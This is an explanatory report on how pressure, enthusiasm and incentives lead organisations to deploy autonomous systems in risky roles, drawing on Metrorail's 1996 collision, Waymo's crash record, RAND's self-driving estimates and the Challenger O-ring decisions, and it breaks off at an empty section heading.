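# How organisational pressure and enthusiasm shape decisions to deploy autonomous AI systems in risky roles

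## What a deployment decision involves and where it can go wrong

Autonomous systems carry out a task without a person directing each step. They drive trains, adjust drug doses, steer weapons, and write and run software. A role is risky if an error in it can kill, injure or cause large losses that are hard to reverse. An organisation would normally find out how dangerous a system is before deciding whether to use it in such a role, but some go ahead even when their own risk assessment is missing, weak or unfavourable. Sociologists, engineers and psychologists have studied such decisions since the 1970s, mainly in spaceflight, nuclear power, aviation and rail, and several papers from 2026 apply their findings to AI.

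### The stages of the decision

A deployment decision is the choice to let a system act in real conditions, widen what it may do, or remove a human check on it. It usually has five stages. First, someone proposes a use, such as a head of department, a commander with an unmet need or a supplier's sales team. Someone then assesses the risk, typically a safety engineer, a military test agency or, in an AI company, the staff who evaluate a model before release. Next, an executive, a board or a minister authorises the use, in some industries only with a regulator's consent. Operators then run the system, supervising it and stepping in when it fails. Finally, someone reviews the results and can narrow or withdraw the permission.

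One person often holds several of these roles, and a proposer who also picks the assessor is likely to get a favourable assessment. Review is the easiest stage to skip because a system already in use can keep running without further approval.

Giving an existing system more freedom can change the risk as much as buying a new one, but it may attract less attention. A purchase involves a contract, a budget line and perhaps a public announcement, while raising a dose limit or letting a software agent make payments without approval may take only a memo. Whoever assessed the system did so with the old limit or the human check in place. If people were correcting the system during that time, its good record partly reflects their work.

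### A human check removed: Washington, 1995

Metrorail in Washington, D.C., is an unusually well-documented case. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, described it in *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996). Trains ran automatically with an operator aboard, but for most of the system's 20 years controllers had routinely let operators drive manually in bad weather. Operators also drove manually one day a week to keep in practice, and on the first trip each morning in case the rails were wet or a work crew had left tools on them.

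In mid-November 1995 an unusual number of trains came in with flat spots on their wheels. Some evidence pointed to manual driving, though nobody knew the cause. On 17 November engineers began to plan tests to find it, but management did not wait for them. That same day the superintendent of the control centre issued a notice that barred manual driving in bad weather except in an emergency, acting on what he said was guidance from his superior. Three days later a second memorandum also ended the weekly practice and the manual first trip. The superior later described the earlier trials of automatic running in bad weather as "a limited, undocumented type of thing". Neither the railway's general manager nor its director of safety knew of the change beforehand. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1996) to the railway, the NTSB added that management had bypassed the formal procedure for changing a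 rule, under which other departments would have scrutinised the plan.

So the same few managers proposed and authorised the change, with hardly any assessment. Nobody reviewed the results either, although the figures were available. Trains overran station platforms 14 times between 1 and 17 November, 49 times in the rest of the month, when less rain fell, and 85 times in December. Wheel damage had prompted the change, but the railway counted 82 flat spots in the six weeks before it and 92 in the six weeks after. The NTSB accepted that other factors might have affected both counts, but criticised the railway for not reviewing the figures.

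On the snowy evening of 6 January 1996, several trains slid past their platforms. One of the two controllers on the line said afterwards that he had repeatedly asked to let operators drive by hand, and that his superintendent had refused each time. Train T-111 then overran Rockville station by one car. Because its front car was beyond the platform circuit, the train did not receive the reduced speed limit of 59 miles per hour and defaulted to 75. The operator reported the speed, and the controller told him to stay in automatic mode. At the next station, Shady Grove, the train ran about 470 feet past the platform and hit a parked train. The collision killed the operator but did not injure the two passengers.

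No part had broken, and both the signalling and the device that controls wheel slide met their specifications, but those specifications were incompatible. The signalling design assumed that a train at 75 miles per hour could slow by at least 1.65 miles per hour each second, while the wheel-slide specification required only 0.88 on the slipperiest rails it covered. Operators had been able to allow for slippery rails by driving manually in bad weather, but management ended this practice without having understood the mismatch. The NTSB objected to "total faith in technology", but it acknowledged that human operators had caused most of Metrorail's accidents and incidents, and it did not conclude that people drive trains better than machines do.

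By 2024 Metrorail was preparing to return to automatic operation through a longer process. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, an outside overseer, reported in *Automatic Train Operation Violations* (2024) that the railway was doing safety certification work for automatic operation in specific circumstances, which the commission was reviewing. The railway's draft plan kept manual mode for several scenarios.

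### Pressure and enthusiasm

Two forces recur in decisions like Metrorail's. Organisational pressure consists of deadlines, costs, targets, rivalry or orders that leave decision-makers worse off if they delay or refuse. Enthusiasm is willingness to adopt a system out of belief in it, without being ordered to. They can lead to the same unsafe approval in different ways, as the example of a hypothetical hospital will show.

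A manufacturer offers a hospital a system that sets the dose of sedatives in intensive care and adjusts it through the night on its own. The manufacturer's trials left out patients with kidney failure, whose bodies clear the drug slowly, so nobody knows whether the doses are safe for them.

Suppose the hospital is short of night nurses, its management has promised savings by April, and the manufacturer's discount ends on Friday. The pharmacist who assesses the system notices the gap and asks for a three-month trial. The medical director agrees with the pharmacist but can't wait three months. She approves the system and tells the night nurses to watch kidney patients closely, even though there are too few nurses on that shift.

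In a second version of this case, there is no shortage, savings target or discount. The head of intensive care has seen the system at work in another hospital and admires it. He volunteers his own ward, writes the assessment himself, and never asks which patients the trials left out. The medical director signs because the doctor who knows most about the subject has recommended the system.

The kidney patients face the same danger whether pressure or enthusiasm led to the deployment, but the remedies differ. More time would have let the pharmacist run her trial, but the head of intensive care would have used it to prepare the launch. An independent assessor might have caught his omission, whereas the pharmacist was already independent and her finding was set aside to meet the deadline. An investigator will probably find a warning on file that somebody overrode if pressure drove the decision.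 If enthusiasm drove it, there may be no warning on file, but that doesn't mean anyone considered the risk.

In real organisations, pressure and enthusiasm occur together. Metrorail's managers were in a hurry to stop the damage to their trains' wheels, and they also believed in the automatic system, which one of them called "the safest operating mode we have". The NTSB suggested that this belief could be one reason why apparently nobody in the management chain seriously questioned the ban. Another possible reason is that people didn't hear about the decision and so couldn't object, since employees told investigators that important information stayed within a tight circle around the deputy general manager unless he released it.

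### Safety culture

How much weight people give a warning that conflicts with other goals depends on their organisation's shared values and habits, which are usually called its safety culture. The term comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert group that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in 1986 in its report on the international review meeting that followed the Chernobyl accident. The term spread faster than agreement on its meaning, and the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues receive "as an overriding priority" the attention their significance warrants.

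From this definition, the group concluded that an operating company should state in writing that safety overrides production and project schedules if necessary. Large organisations should also have an internal unit that monitors safety, is independent of those it monitors, and reports to senior management. The group predicted that companies would say they already did all this, so it asked for visible evidence of the attitudes behind the procedures. It also warned that good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically.

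The definition describes a good safety culture, so explaining an accident by the lack of one comes close to saying that it happened because people did not put safety first. The concept explains more when an investigator can point to something specific, such as who could stop a launch, or what happened to the last person who tried. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers have failed to learn from past disasters, raises the related objection that engineers tend to treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. It argues that permission to raise a concern changes little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat such a concern as decisive.

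### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In psychology, *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes four ways people deal with automation. These terms help to sort failures by who causes them.

*Use* is the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Trust, workload and perceived risk influence this choice, but people differ so much that it is hard to predict.

*Misuse* is over-reliance, where the operator stops checking the machine or follows it when it is wrong. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

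*Disuse* is neglect or under-use of automation that could help. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms commonly cause disuse, and they often arise because the designer ignored how rare the danger is. For example, an alarm might catch every real fault and sound wrongly in only 1 per cent of the checks without a fault. If one check in 10,000 meets a real fault, the alarm will sound about 101 times in those 10,000 checks, and about 100 of those alarms will be false, so operators soon learn to ignore it.

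*Abuse* occurs when designers automate a function, or managers introduce the automation, "without due regard for the consequences for human performance", and the operator is left with whatever tasks the machine does not do. The word does not imply malice. Designers hope to gain safety by reducing human involvement, but Lee and Seppelt explain in *Human Factors in Automation Design* that the people who remain become more important as the automation becomes more powerful.

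Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote misuse and disuse, so an investigator who finds an operator at fault has reason to keep asking questions. After the Shady Grove collision, the deputy general manager for operations asked how the train operator and the control centre could have thought it normal to run at 75 miles per hour, and called it a bad decision. Their conduct looks like misuse when taken alone, but the superintendent of the control centre told investigators that he had earlier asked what to do with a train at that speed and had been told to let it continue. Managers had also ended the weekly practice that kept operators able to take over. By Parasuraman and Riley's definition this was abuse, and the operators' over-reliance followed from it.

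### The line of research

The wider study of organisations and disasters began with the British sociologist Barry Turner, who argued in 1978 that disasters incubate for years while people overlook warning signs that do not fit their beliefs about hazards. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that catastrophic failure is inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways with little slack between them. In her 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, Diane Vaughan traced how competent people came to accept a known fault as normal, which she called the normalisation of deviance. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described in 1997 how pressure to save money and effort pushes everyday work towards the limit of what is safe. The American engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including managers and regulators, so an accident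 can happen even when every component works as specified, as at Shady Grove.

Three papers from 2026 apply this work to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* draws mainly on Leveson, Perrow and Vaughan to argue that a model's good test scores do not make the system around it safe. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues apply Vaughan's concept to frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* examines researchers' own habits and calls on them to adopt the documentation, adversarial testing and layered checks found in "high-reliability organisations", which do dangerous work with few accidents.

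Kroll and colleagues disagree with Barkett and colleagues about what the danger is. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, and of disasters from hypothetical future inventions, especially when it draws attention away from systems already in use. They also deny that AI is so new that it needs its own science of safety. Barkett and colleagues take the risk from more powerful models seriously, and think the laboratories are in a worse position than NASA or Boeing were because they are younger and their systems are harder to understand. But their argument does not depend on any forecast, because they expect the same organisational dynamics however capable the models become. They chose three disasters as evidence because investigators had documented them so fully: *Challenger*, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They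 concede that such cases can establish how an organisation drifts into failure, but not how often drift leads to failure.

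## How incentives lower the bar for deployment

An organisation that knows its system is dangerous may still gain by deploying it. Whether it gains depends on what the system earns, what delay costs, and how much of the damage from an accident the organisation would have to pay for.

### A threshold for deployment

Suppose an organisation must either deploy a system now or hold it back. Deployment brings a gain, B. Holding back forgoes that gain and also costs the organisation D, for example in customers who go to a rival or in a penalty for missing a date. An accident would cost society L in total, but the organisation would bear only a share of it, k, because victims, insurers or the state would absorb the rest. If p is the probability that deployment leads to an accident, the organisation can expect B − pkL from deploying and −D from holding back. Deployment is the better choice for it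 as long as

p < (B + D) / (kL)

Suppose, using invented figures, that an organisation would gain $10 million by deploying a system (B) and lose $5 million by waiting (D). An accident would cause $1,000 million in losses (L), of which the organisation would pay a tenth (k = 0.1), or $100 million. It therefore deploys whenever the accident probability is below 15/100, or 15 per cent. Society bears the full $1,000 million. If the $5 million would simply go to a rival, society loses only the $10 million gain by waiting, so it should accept the system only if the accident probability is below 10/1,000, or 1 per cent.

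When the risk of an accident is between 1 and 15 per cent, the organisation is better off deploying but society is worse off. At 5 per cent, for instance, the organisation expects to make 5 by deploying and to lose 5 by waiting, while society expects a loss of 50 for a gain of 10. Even if a risk assessor reported the 5 per cent correctly and management believed it, the deployment would still go ahead. The higher risk also adds up over many deployments. An organisation that makes ten independent deployments, each with a risk just under 15 per cent, has about an 80 per cent chance of at least one accident. At 1 per cent each, the chance is just under 10 per cent.

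The formula assumes that the organisation knows p and cares only about its own expected costs. Many organisations also care about the people they might harm, which has the same effect as a higher k. Others never estimate p, as happened at Metrorail.

### Liability, deadlines and bonuses

Changing one figure at a time in the illustrative case moves the organisation's threshold as follows.

| Change | B + D | Organisation's loss in an accident | Threshold |
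|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 100 | 15% |
| Delay costs nothing (D = 0) | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Tight deadline (D = 20) | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Organisation bears half the loss (k = 0.5) | 15 | 500 | 3% |
| Organisation bears the whole loss (k = 1) | 15 | 1,000 | 1.5% |
| Organisation owes 100 but owns only 50 | 15 | 50 | 30% |

Even an organisation that bears the whole loss will deploy at a risk of up to 1.5 per cent instead of 1, because it also counts the customers it would lose to its rival by holding back. A court would have to charge it one and a half times the damage to bring that threshold down to 1 per cent. Liability also deters less once damages exceed what the organisation owns. A company with assets of 50 can lose no more than 50, which doubles its threshold.

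A deadline can make D, the cost of delay, depend on the date. In the hypothetical hospital whose discount on a dosing system ends on Friday, delay is expensive on Thursday. By the following Monday the discount has expired, and waiting another month costs far less. The same evidence about kidney patients might therefore stop the purchase on Monday but not on Thursday, even though the system's safety hasn't changed. Rivalry between AI companies also raises D, since a competitor's launch can make a later one worth less.

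The person who approves a deployment may have a different risk threshold from the organisation. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of 0.2 for launching on time. An accident would cost her 1 in lost earnings, but there is an even chance that she will have changed jobs by then and avoid the loss. Her expected loss from an accident is therefore 0.5, so she gains by launching at any risk below 0.2/0.5, or 40 per cent, far above her employer's 15 per cent. If the employer instead pays the bonus some years later, and only if no accident has occurred, her threshold falls to 0.2/0.7, or about 29 per cent. This example shows the direction in which incentives move the threshold, but not how strongly real managers respond, which is an empirical question.

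Incentives also affect how hard people look for risks. Kroll and colleagues argue that incentives shift effort from safety work to improving what a product can do, because people see safety work as adding cost and delay. For example, Boeing suppressed many safety activities for a new subsystem on the 737 MAX under business pressure. It argued to regulators that the subsystem's success on the KC-46 military tanker was enough evidence, although the airliner's version had key differences that pilots were not told about. Boeing could deploy the subsystem without knowingly accepting a high risk, because its estimate of the risk was low and it had done little to check that estimate.

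### Rasmussen's model

The threshold describes a choice that somebody makes at one moment, after considering the odds. Danger can also build up without such a choice. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) reported that decisions were very difficult to isolate in his field studies, because people doing familiar work pick from known options by habit and know-how.

His model starts from the freedom every job leaves people in how they do it. Instructions can't cover every situation, so people fill the gaps themselves, and in practice nobody follows the rules exactly, except as a form of strike, as civil servants sometimes do. Three boundaries limit this freedom. Beyond the first, the organisation fails economically; beyond the second, the workload is more than people will accept; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe.

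Inside these boundaries people keep trying small variations, such as a quicker sequence or a skipped check, which Rasmussen compared to the Brownian movement of molecules in a gas. The variations would have no overall direction on their own, but managers favour those that save money, which moves work away from economic failure, and workers favour those that save effort, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures push work towards the safety boundary, and an accident may follow if a step across it is irreversible. Safety campaigns can push back, but Rasmussen thought they work only while they continue.

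Backup protection makes the boundary harder to find, because when one of several independent defences lapses, nothing happens and nobody notices. Whether a shortcut in one department is safe then depends on what other departments have done with their own defences. Rasmussen's main example was the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. His chart of the causes includes equipment that a shipyard had added, overloaded trucks, excess passengers, time pressure from operations management and a changed docking procedure. People in different parts of the company had been trying to save money in their own work, and none could see how their decisions combined.

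The model explains how an organisation can come to run a risk that nobody in it would have approved. It fits cases where an organisation gradually loosens an autonomous system's limits, because each new permission saves some money or effort and none looks like a decision to run an unsafe system. The model also implies that removing the immediate cause of an accident may achieve little, since Rasmussen expected some other ordinary variation to set off the accident later. Added protection can also help less than expected, because people adapt to it and use up the extra margin, as Rasmussen illustrated with radar and anti-lock brakes.

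The model's weak point is that organisations have no good way to measure how close they are to the safety boundary. They can see from their accounts how close they are to economic failure, and staff complain about overload, but a lapsed defence has no visible effect, and the criteria people actually work by are often implicit in local practice. Rasmussen wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel", and he thought the difficulty of measurement varied with the kind of hazard. On a building site, managers can count injuries and see whether safety is getting worse. Nuclear meltdowns have to be so rare that designers can't rely on past accidents to estimate the risk, so they have to predict it from a model and then check in operation that each defence still works.

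The evidence for the model is also one-sided. Rasmussen drew on reports about the disasters at Zeebrugge, Chernobyl and the chemical plants at Bhopal and Flixborough. Organisations that stayed safe under the same pressure don't become the subject of court reports. A fair test would record the pressure and the state of the defences in many organisations beforehand, then compare their later safety records. Without such a test, the model describes a plausible way for an accident to happen but not how likely it is.

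Rasmussen thought that working close to a known boundary might be safer than demanding excessive margins, which pressure would wear away in unpredictable ways. Wide margins can also do harm if they keep a useful system out of service.

### When delay costs lives

The 1 per cent threshold for society assumed that D was a transfer between rivals. But if the system would prevent deaths, society's calculation should also include the deaths that delay allows. Suppose that delay in the illustrative case allows harm worth 200. Society's threshold becomes (10 + 200)/1,000, or 21 per cent, which is higher than the organisation's 15 per cent. An organisation that earns nothing from the lives it saves would then be too cautious, and pressure to deploy would improve its decision.

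Road safety is the clearest example of the argument that delaying deployment does harm. Scanlon, in a conference paper on vehicle safety, describes the harm from going without a new safety technology as accumulating over time. Designers proposed airbags as early as the 1950s, but the public could not buy a car with them until General Motors offered one in the early 1970s. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents American state road-safety offices, complained in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause. The Pentagon has made a military version of the argument, that slowness is the greater risk.

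In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated how delaying the sale of self-driving cars would affect road deaths. They compared allowing sales once the cars are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Their model estimates yearly road deaths with and without the cars. The user has to supply the growth in traffic, the safety of ordinary cars, how quickly people adopt self-driving cars, how those cars change the amount people travel, and how safe they are at launch and later. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), Kalra and Groves stress that the model does not predict the pace of adoption or of improvement.

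Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* describes a study of 500 scenarios. Allowing autonomous cars on sale once they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of the scenarios over 15 years, and under every combination of conditions explored over 30 years. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two scenarios in detail. In the first, cars that are 10 per cent safer than people go on sale in 2020, become about 90 per cent safer by 2035, and account for 80 per cent of all miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers trust them more, and the cars account for 80 per cent of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by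 2070.

Much of this difference comes from assuming that cars improve by driving many miles on public roads. Under that assumption, the cars in the first scenario become 90 per cent safer five years before cars go on sale in the second. If developers could make the same progress with small supervised fleets, waiting would lead to far fewer extra deaths. The comparison also depends on the early cars being 10 per cent safer than human drivers, and Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted way to establish this.

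Kalra did not recommend the most permissive policy. She warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right standard was "probably somewhere in between". Later events support her warning. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) notes that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing self-driving vehicles, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

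Before an autonomous car goes on sale, it is close to impossible to prove by test driving alone that it is 10 per cent safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, put the distance needed at hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. A rough calculation shows why. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and more than 37,000 people died on their roads in 2016, or about one for every 81 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5 per cent chance of covering 243 million miles without a death, so driving that far without one would be reasonable evidence that a fleet is safer. By the same standard, distinguishing a fleet that is 10 per cent safer from one that is no safer takes more than 20 billion miles, with only a 50 per cent chance of a clear result.

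### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has run driverless taxis in Phoenix since 2020 and later expanded to other American cities. The main peer-reviewed assessment is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, which covers 56.7 million driverless miles. It compares Waymo's crash rates across eleven crash types with those of human drivers, which are calculated from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Injury crashes involving a single vehicle also fell significantly. The later paper's own analysis compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, so it gives no crash rates, but its results are consistent with these reductions.

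Kusano and colleagues relied on Waymo's own mileage figures. Teoh and colleagues also relied on them for the first large outside check, because no national rule requires companies to report how far their cars drive. They did the check for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American motor insurers fund. Their paper is a preprint submitted to a journal.

Until 2025, driverless companies had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported to the police. To make the two comparable, Teoh and colleagues collected the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents on private land, and incidents with the automation switched off. They read the accounts of the remaining 736 incidents, which covered all companies,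 and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22 per cent of them to the police.

Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas and years was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower. Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40 per cent less often. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* gives reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small.

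Waymo reports that its cars had driven about 271 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, with 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It puts the difference at 55 crashes, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only three or four deaths over that distance, too few for a firm comparison of death rates. Federal records list one death in a crash involving a Waymo car in the year to May 2026, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Data*. A motorcyclist hit the back of the car, fell into the road, and died after another car ran over him.

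The comparison has other limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains that during the IIHS study Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways, where human drivers have 22 per cent of their police-reported crashes. The researchers left freeways out of the human figures as well, so the comparison is fair, but only for city streets. Driverless cars also often travel empty, which lowers the number of people they can injure but doesn't affect the 68 per cent reduction in crashes. The researchers could not match the two groups by time of day, and they acknowledge that their reading of the crash accounts was subjective.

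Critics also object that the human baseline includes people who drive drunk, tired or in old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that comparing Waymo's cars with this average mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. A sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. The average is still the right comparison for a decision about total road deaths if the taxis replace average driving, but the benefit shrinks if they mostly replace careful drivers or bus trips.

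In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepted that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but warned that the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### When the argument holds

Waymo's record is good evidence that delay can lead to avoidable injuries, and probably deaths, but it is weaker evidence for launching cars that are 10 per cent better than human drivers. In 2024, Kusano and colleagues published an earlier comparison, covering 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's cars already had an injury-crash rate 80 per cent below that of human drivers. The company had also expanded slowly, from 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 to 20.9 million there in 2024. The cars were therefore much safer than human drivers by the time many were on the road,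 so their record cannot show what would have happened if a barely better car had gone on sale everywhere.

Before an organisation argues that delaying an autonomous system will lose lives, it needs to have measured the system's benefit in the conditions where it plans to use it. Injury rates provide that evidence for Waymo on city streets. Freeways have to be assessed separately, and in May 2026 the company suspended freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. Makers of other autonomous systems can't rely on Waymo's results. Teoh and colleagues limit their findings to the vehicles they studied, and could not calculate a crash rate for any other company because none published enough mileage data. If nobody has measured the benefit, any estimate of the lives lost to delay is a guess, and a company that stands to gain from an early launch has a reason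 to overestimate.

The possible harm must also be bounded. A car crash harms only the people nearby, so regulators can track the crash rate as the fleet grows and suspend a permit if it rises. The average harm observed so far is a poor guide if a single failure could outweigh all the benefits. A system that prevented 100 deaths a year but had a 1 per cent chance each year of causing 20,000 would cause, on average, 100 more deaths a year than it prevented. Yet it would have a 90 per cent chance of running for ten years without such a failure. Crash figures could understate this risk even for cars, since one faulty software update could reach a whole fleet at once.

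Finally, the argument is strongest where a system can improve only through wide use. RAND's projections depend on this condition, which is plausible for driving because rare situations turn up only over great distances. It is much less plausible for the hospital's dosing system. The hospital lacked knowledge about patients with kidney failure, and the pharmacist's three-month trial would have supplied some of it while doctors watched. Waiting would have delayed any benefit to other patients by three months, but the medical director could have reduced that delay by approving the system only for patients without kidney failure.

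## How a run without accidents comes to count as proof of safety

Many organisations judge how large a risk is from their own record. If a system has worked for years without an accident, people come to regard it as safe, sometimes even when it has shown signs of damage all along. The best-documented example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The presidential commission on the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, reported that year. Vaughan later developed her concept of the normalisation of deviance from the same case.

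### How O-ring damage became acceptable

Two solid-fuel boosters, which the company Morton Thiokol built for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, lifted the shuttle off the ground. Each was a stack of four steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments to keep the burning gas inside, and putty shielded the rings from the heat. According to the Rogers Commission, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings.

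Thiokol had predicted that pressure would tighten the joint, but in a 1977 test the joint opened, which could leave the backup ring no longer pressed against the metal. Engineers at Marshall called the design unacceptable and, in a 1978 memo, warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to this memo or to a second one a year later. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. It was the deepest damage they ever found on a primary ring between segments, but nobody mentioned it at the top-level review before the next flight.

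Over the following years NASA and Thiokol kept finding problems with the joint and kept finding reasons to fly.

| Date | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | The backup ring might not seal once pressure passed 40 per cent of its maximum | NASA still listed the joint as having a backup |
| December 1982 | Marshall's managers accepted that the backup might fail | NASA relisted the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
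| February 1984 | Gas eroded two primary rings on one flight | Thiokol calculated a maximum erosion of 0.090 inches, and NASA accepted "the possibility of some O-ring erosion" |
| January 1985 | Soot got past primary rings on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C) | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| June 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and the backup was eroded too | Marshall made the problem a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

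NASA's managers had a technical argument for each decision. They waived the rule on backups because they believed the backup ring would still work unless several dimensions of the joint were at their worst at once. They accepted erosion because a ring had still sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing, slightly more than the calculated maximum. Erosion of 0.171 inches in a nozzle joint exceeded that limit, but Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, said the limit applied only to rings that had sealed. He argued that this ring had probably been faulty from the start and that a leak check at too low a pressure had missed the fault. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it should also have been suspect for the joints between segments. Mulloy answered that those joints already had a leak check at a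 higher pressure.

The stronger leak check itself caused damage, because the air blew holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas reach the rings. On the first nine flights, when the test pressure was mostly 50 or 100 pounds per square inch, inspectors found damage in only one joint between segments. After NASA raised the pressure to 200, they found it on more than half the missions. Thiokol and Marshall both knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure because it let them check whether a ring could seal.

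Mulloy waived the launch constraint six times in a row before *Challenger*, and the two levels of management above him did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Some engineers objected. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol wrote to his vice-president that if the nozzle joint's failure recurred in a joint between segments, it would be "a jump ball" whether that joint held, and that people would die if it did not.

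### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The forecast for *Challenger*'s launch was 26°F (−3°C), far colder than the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would be slower to seal the joint, like "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge". Thiokol's bench tests from 1985 supported him. As test plates moved apart, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal, but at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

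Marshall's managers had serious objections. Somebody pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Mulloy cited tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint. He also complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that it might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Even Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who argued for delay, could see why NASA questioned the 53-degree limit. But he couldn't understand why NASA would accept a launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which the motor was supposed to be qualified.

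Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting until they saw nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that it now recommended launching.

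Boisjoly testified that the engineers had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe" to launch, the reverse of a normal review. Lund also said that he had always had to convince Marshall that the motor was ready, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He did not notice the change until days later.

No engineer could have met that demand. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out at the hearing that five of the joints did not fail the next day, so a proof that cold joints fail would have been wrong. The engineers could show only that nobody knew how the joint would behave at that temperature. This did not prove the motor unsafe, but it would have been enough to stop the launch if Thiokol had still had to prove the motor safe.

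The people with authority over the launch never heard about the argument. Late that night Mulloy telephoned the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, and told him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. He did not mention the O-rings, because he considered the question settled at his own level. The Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. The next morning, with the joints at about 31°F, the seals in a joint of the right booster failed. The Commission identified this failure as the cause of the disaster.

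### The flights missing from the comparison

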